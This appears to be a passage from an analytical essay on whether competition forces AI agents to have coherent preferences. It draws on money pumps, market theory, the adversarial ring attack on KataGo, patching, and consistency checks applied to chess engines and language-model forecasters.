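In the comments, a critic replied that every theorem has assumptions, and proved a small one about money pumps. If an agent can state what it would pay to move from any situation to any other, and no series of trades can drain its money, its preferences aren't circular. The critic conceded that someone might reject the money-pump premise because nobody is there to run a money pump. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that ruling out circular preferences falls far short of establishing full coherence. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) agrees with Thornley, and adds that maximising expected utility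 isn't always worth the computation and that incoherence can survive both markets and evolution.

*AI prediction case study 5*, an earlier reply to Omohundro by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, deals more directly with competition. They point out that an agent which others could exploit in theory may lose little in practice. People buy extended warranties and fall for marketing gimmicks, but they rarely let anyone take their money repeatedly with the same obvious trick. An AI that was equally good at limiting its losses would have little reason to become fully rational. It might also have a reason not to, since turning its values into a precise utility function could permanently leave some of them out. They think the pressure to become fully rational is greatest in a highly competitive environment, where somebody is likely to exploit any weakness.

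Laibson and Yariv (2007) show in *Safety in Markets* that competition can also have the opposite effect, protecting many kinds of inconsistent consumer whom a monopolist could exploit. A single dealer could charge a customer the most they would pay for each change of mind, but rival dealers undercut one another until the extra profit is gone. An earlier version with the same title (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) found that when trading costs nothing, people in competitive markets almost never trade their way into a loss. When trading has costs, such losses become plausible only for people who are wrong about their own future behaviour. A market full of skilled traders can therefore put little pressure on incoherent ones.

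One adversary's wins against KataGo don't reduce what another can win, so Go has no equivalent of undercutting. The result about markets explains how inconsistent preferences can survive among competitors, but not how KataGo's error survived.

### From Go blunders to preferences

Exploitable behaviour leads to actual losses only if a rival brings about a situation where the fault matters. A money pump needs a dealer who makes the right offers in the right order, and the ring attack needs an opponent who builds the ring. As with any error in a game, the loss is the size of the mistake multiplied by how often it comes up. Having many skilled rivals doesn't by itself make a particular mistake come up.

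Beyond this shared requirement, KataGo is only an analogy for an incoherent agent. KataGo was trained almost entirely to win, so its preferences are very simple. It fails because it has a false belief about whether some stones are safe, and the rules of Go determine what the correct belief is. Someone with circular preferences may have no false beliefs, and nothing determines which preference they should give up. KataGo's record is therefore evidence that competition can leave a serious mistake uncorrected, but it isn't evidence that advanced AI will have circular preferences.

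Circular preferences may also be much easier to discover. Suppose an agent ranks 100 goods consistently except for three that form a circle. A dealer who tests three goods at a time, chosen at random, has one chance in 161,700 of picking the right three. But there are only 4,950 pairs of goods, so a dealer who asks about every pair is certain to find the circle. A Go player can't question KataGo about every position, so the size of the game gave KataGo a protection that the agent lacks.

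### A field of rivals

A constructed example shows how many exploiters it takes before competition favours removing a flaw. A policy plays against a field of rivals, and a share s of them are exploiters. They beat the flawed policy in 95% of games and a repaired version in only 5%. The repair has a side effect, which is to lower the policy's win rate against everyone else by c. On average it gains 0.9s and loses c(1 − s), so it pays only if

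0.9s > c(1 − s), which means s > c ÷ (0.9 + c).

If the repair causes a loss of 0.2 percentage points (c = 0.002), exploiters must make up more than 0.22% of the field.

| Cost of the repair against ordinary rivals | Share of exploiters above which the repair pays | Roughly one rival in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 percentage points | 0.022% | 4,500 |
| 0.2 percentage points | 0.22% | 450 |
| 2 percentage points | 2.2% | 46 |
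| 16 percentage points | 15% | 7 |

The last row is based on the KataGo network that went through nine rounds of adversarial training. It won 34% of its games against the original network, 16 points below an even score. The training may not explain the whole gap, but if a 16-point deficit were typical, the original would do better in a field with fewer than 15% exploiters.

Below the threshold, selection favours the flawed policy. If one rival in a thousand is an exploiter, a repair might add 0.09 percentage points to the win rate by stopping exploiters but lose 0.2 points elsewhere. Above the threshold, selection favours the repair, but the advantage may take a long time to show. If exploiters make up 0.5% of the field, the same repair raises the overall win rate by about a quarter of a percentage point, and distinguishing that from luck at two standard errors takes at least about 160,000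 games.

Exploiters also have to do well enough to stay in the contest. Suppose they win 95% of games against rivals that have the flaw and 5% against those that don't. If a share f of their opponents has the flaw, they win 0.05 + 0.9f of their games overall, which is more than half only when most opponents have the flaw. If one opponent in ten has it, they win 14%, and a contest that rewards overall results soon eliminates them.

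The adversary that beat KataGo won so few games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo that its average win rate over the three programs is about 36%. A tournament that kept only players with winning records would eliminate the one participant that had found KataGo's worst weakness.

The two effects can balance. Suppose a population contains flawed players, repaired players and exploiters, and a repaired player wins 49.8% of games against a flawed one. The three types form a cycle, since exploiters beat flawed players, flawed players narrowly beat repaired ones, and repaired players beat exploiters. All three do equally well when exploiters make up 0.22% of the population and the rest is split evenly between flawed and repaired players. Under simple models of selection, the shares circle this point instead of settling on it. In a population of a thousand, 0.22% is about two players. If those two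 disappear by chance, the flaw's small advantage lets it spread to everyone, until somebody rediscovers the exploit.

### Strength and knowledge of the flaw

The exploiters in this example lose to everyone who lacks the flaw, but a real exploiter may also be good at the game. Kellin Pelrine, who beat KataGo and Leela Zero with the ring attack, was already a strong amateur. Studying the adversary's games taught him where the programs were weak but didn't make him a much better player.

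Strong players can reach the positions where KataGo fails, as Pelrine did in his wins. They hadn't done so before because they didn't know there was anything to gain. His wins count against the simplest explanation of why strong opponents never reach these positions, which is that strong play leads elsewhere.

People disagreed about how much credit such a win deserves. The person who opened the debate on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* compared the attack to preparing for a match against the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. If a computer found a flaw in one of Carlsen's openings and a player used it to beat him, the player would still have won. A player can't memorise every continuation, so the computer's discovery has to be simple enough to understand and apply in new positions. A critic replied that if the player could have questioned a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of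 times, it would be doubtful who had really beaten him.

Both sides agree that the decisive factor was information about one opponent, which ordinary play had not supplied, so the dispute over credit doesn't affect the question of what competition removes. A rating doesn't separate this information from general skill. Wang and colleagues pointed out in the same debate that someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-rated human would be rated about 3245, within the world's top 250. The adversary won that share against ELF OpenGo, which is stronger than any human, but then lost to a weak amateur.

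General skill helps once a player knows the flaw. Pelrine failed more than 20 times before he managed one of the later ring attacks, and a beginner would probably never have managed it. A skilled player also keeps winning ordinary games, so a field that rewards overall results would eliminate the adversary but not a skilled player who exploits the flaw.

Competition among skilled rivals tends to expose mistakes that lose games to opponents who are simply trying to play well. But it can leave mistakes that lose games only to opponents who know about them, however strong the rivals are and however long they compete. Once the knowledge spreads, the same rivals may start to exploit these mistakes, and competition can then begin to remove them.

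### What makes a rival look

Whether competition exposes a hidden flaw depends on whether anyone has the means and the motive to search for it. Wang and colleagues had unusually good means because KataGo's developers publish its networks, so the team could run a copy and lose to it in private as often as they liked. A player who can practise only in real matches loses one every time an experiment fails.

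Trials were also much easier to run than trials against people. The adversary played about a million training games, which would take over 2,700 years against a human champion who played one game a day. The search still took a lot of computation, but it would have been impossible without copies of the program that play quickly and never tire.

The copy also stayed the same throughout the search, so the adversary could improve a promising trick step by step. AlphaStar's human opponents lacked this advantage because it played under anonymous accounts, and they couldn't tell when they were facing it again.

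Motive is just as important. A professional Go player earns a living by beating many different people, so effort that helps against only one of them is mostly wasted. The team attacking KataGo wanted to beat KataGo and didn't mind losing to everyone else. OpenAI created the same motive by offering prizes for beating its Dota 2 bot, and visitors had claimed them all by the end of the first night.

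Most competitors don't search for a trick that beats one particular opponent because they won't play that opponent often enough to justify the effort. Suppose a search has one chance in ten of finding a trick that raises a player's win rate against one opponent from 50% to 95%. On average, it adds 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045 wins to each later game against that opponent. If the search takes as much effort as 1,000 wins are worth, it is worthwhile only for someone who expects to play more than 22,000 games against this opponent. A rival who meets the opponent once a year in a tournament won't come close. The search is much easier to justify if thousands of people use identical copies of the opponent, since a trick that beats one copy beats all of them.

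The market result that Laibson and Yariv proved can be read the same way. A monopolist has a motive to study an inconsistent customer because it keeps whatever it can get that customer to pay. A dealer in a competitive market has much less reason to do so because it would soon lose the gain to rivals.

### Harmless flaws, patches and human champions

A policy's failure does no harm if nobody reaches the position where it occurs, and calling it a flaw may seem pedantic. Between 2019 and 2022 KataGo's error about rings did almost no harm, because the amateurs who used the program to analyse their games rarely had a large ring in danger. Removing the error would have taken training time and possibly made the program somewhat weaker.

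But the error was harmless only because of who KataGo's opponents were. Yudkowsky's exception for harmless incoherence covers only faults that could never lead to a worse outcome, whatever anyone did. KataGo's error could always have made it lose, and did so in nearly every game once a suitable opponent appeared, although the program had not changed. Someone who relies on a flaw staying harmless is making a prediction about future opponents, and a good record against past ones is weak support for that prediction when publicity or prizes may attract a different kind.

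Another reply is that developers can repair flaws as people discover them. One participant in the debate about superhuman Go programs welcomed the ring attack because researchers had used AI to find a hidden weakness that they could now remove. This reply is largely right for Go. A lost game does little damage, everyone can see how it was lost, and David Wu added the missing positions to KataGo's training within weeks.

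The reply depends on surviving the first few losses and on each repair covering more than the latest attack. Another participant predicted that the second condition would fail. A network that can't recognise rings in general might learn to guard against them only in the top left corner, where an exploiter keeps building them. When the exploiter moves to the top right, the network adapts but loses its defence in the top left, and the cycle continues indefinitely. Later experiments supported about half of this prediction. New kinds of ring kept beating repaired networks, but the networks that went through nine rounds of repair could still handle the earlier attacks.

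Patching thus adds protection against known attacks, but attackers may keep finding new ones for a long time. That is tolerable in a board game, but patching would be a poor plan where a single loss is too damaging to learn from, or where an attacker can benefit without revealing the method.

A third argument is that human champions probably have flaws of the same kind. If researchers could copy a champion and play a million games against the copy, erasing its memory after each one, they might find a strange plan that wins nearly every time. Nobody can run that test, but people do make predictable mistakes in other settings, and conjurors and confidence tricksters exploit them.

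This is plausible, and nobody can currently test it. It weakens any claim that a blind spot alone shows KataGo understands Go less well than people do. The person who opened the debate about superhuman Go programs nevertheless expected human and program weaknesses to differ in kind. On this view, only another top grandmaster could exploit a pattern of errors in Carlsen's play, even if someone could describe it in words, whereas ordinary amateurs can see that KataGo's ring is about to die. A champion who lost to a bizarre plan would also study the game that evening and be hard to beat that way again, while KataGo repeats its mistake until somebody retrains it.

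If human champions do have hidden flaws, generations of professional competition could leave them in place, which fits the restated thesis. A champion's rivals are highly skilled and have every reason to want to win, but they have no copy of the champion to practise on and only a few games in which to experiment.

### Checks that don't need a rival

If rivals can't be relied on to find a flaw, testers can look for signs of it themselves. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about how much testing it would take to guarantee sound judgement. An ordinary thermostat keeps a room warm only while its surroundings stay the same. If someone wires it to an air conditioner, it chills the room more and more. The theorem concerns an agent that does nearly as well as possible after each of a large family of such changes, including changes that hide some of the information it normally receives.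 Under certain technical assumptions, that agent's choices reveal an approximately correct model of how the relevant parts of its environment work.

The guarantee depends on success under all the changes in the family. A tournament against skilled rivals tests a program only in the situations those rivals happen to create, a much smaller set. The theorem is also limited to single decisions that don't affect the circumstances they depend on, so it doesn't cover a game of Go directly.

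Consistency checks take less effort. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied them to Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned by self-play and is far stronger than any human. People can't verify its evaluation of a difficult position, but they can check whether its evaluations contradict each other. If a player has only one legal move, the position should be worth the same before and after it. The evaluation should also stay the same after the program's own recommended move, or when the board is mirrored and the colours swapped. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating the board shouldn't change the evaluation either. The program was usually consistent, but in a small share of cases it gave very different evaluations to equivalent positions.

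These failures are closer to incoherent preferences than KataGo's blunder is, since the program gives two inconsistent evaluations. But an opponent can't exploit the inconsistency directly. In a money pump, a dealer offers to swap one option for another, and a chess player can't offer to swap the board for its mirror image. The inconsistency hurts the program only if one of the two evaluations leads it to a bad move in a position that an opponent can reach.

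A program can also pass many of these checks while being badly wrong. If it rates a doomed ring as safe in every rotation of the board, it is consistent under rotation. Comparing evaluations before and after the program's chosen moves would work better, because KataGo's estimate often collapses shortly before it loses a ring. But testers can see this only in games that contain a ring, and a sample of ordinary games would hardly ever include one. Wang and colleagues exposed the error clearly by comparing rings with almost identical broken rings, but they already knew what to look for.

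*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured how much an imaginary trader could win from a language model's contradictory predictions. If a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, the trader can sell it a bet on each party for 60 cents that pays a dollar if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar. Models with more consistent predictions also tended to be more accurate. This supports the idea that better agents are usually more coherent, but because the trader was imaginary, losses to rivals can't have made the better forecasters consistent.
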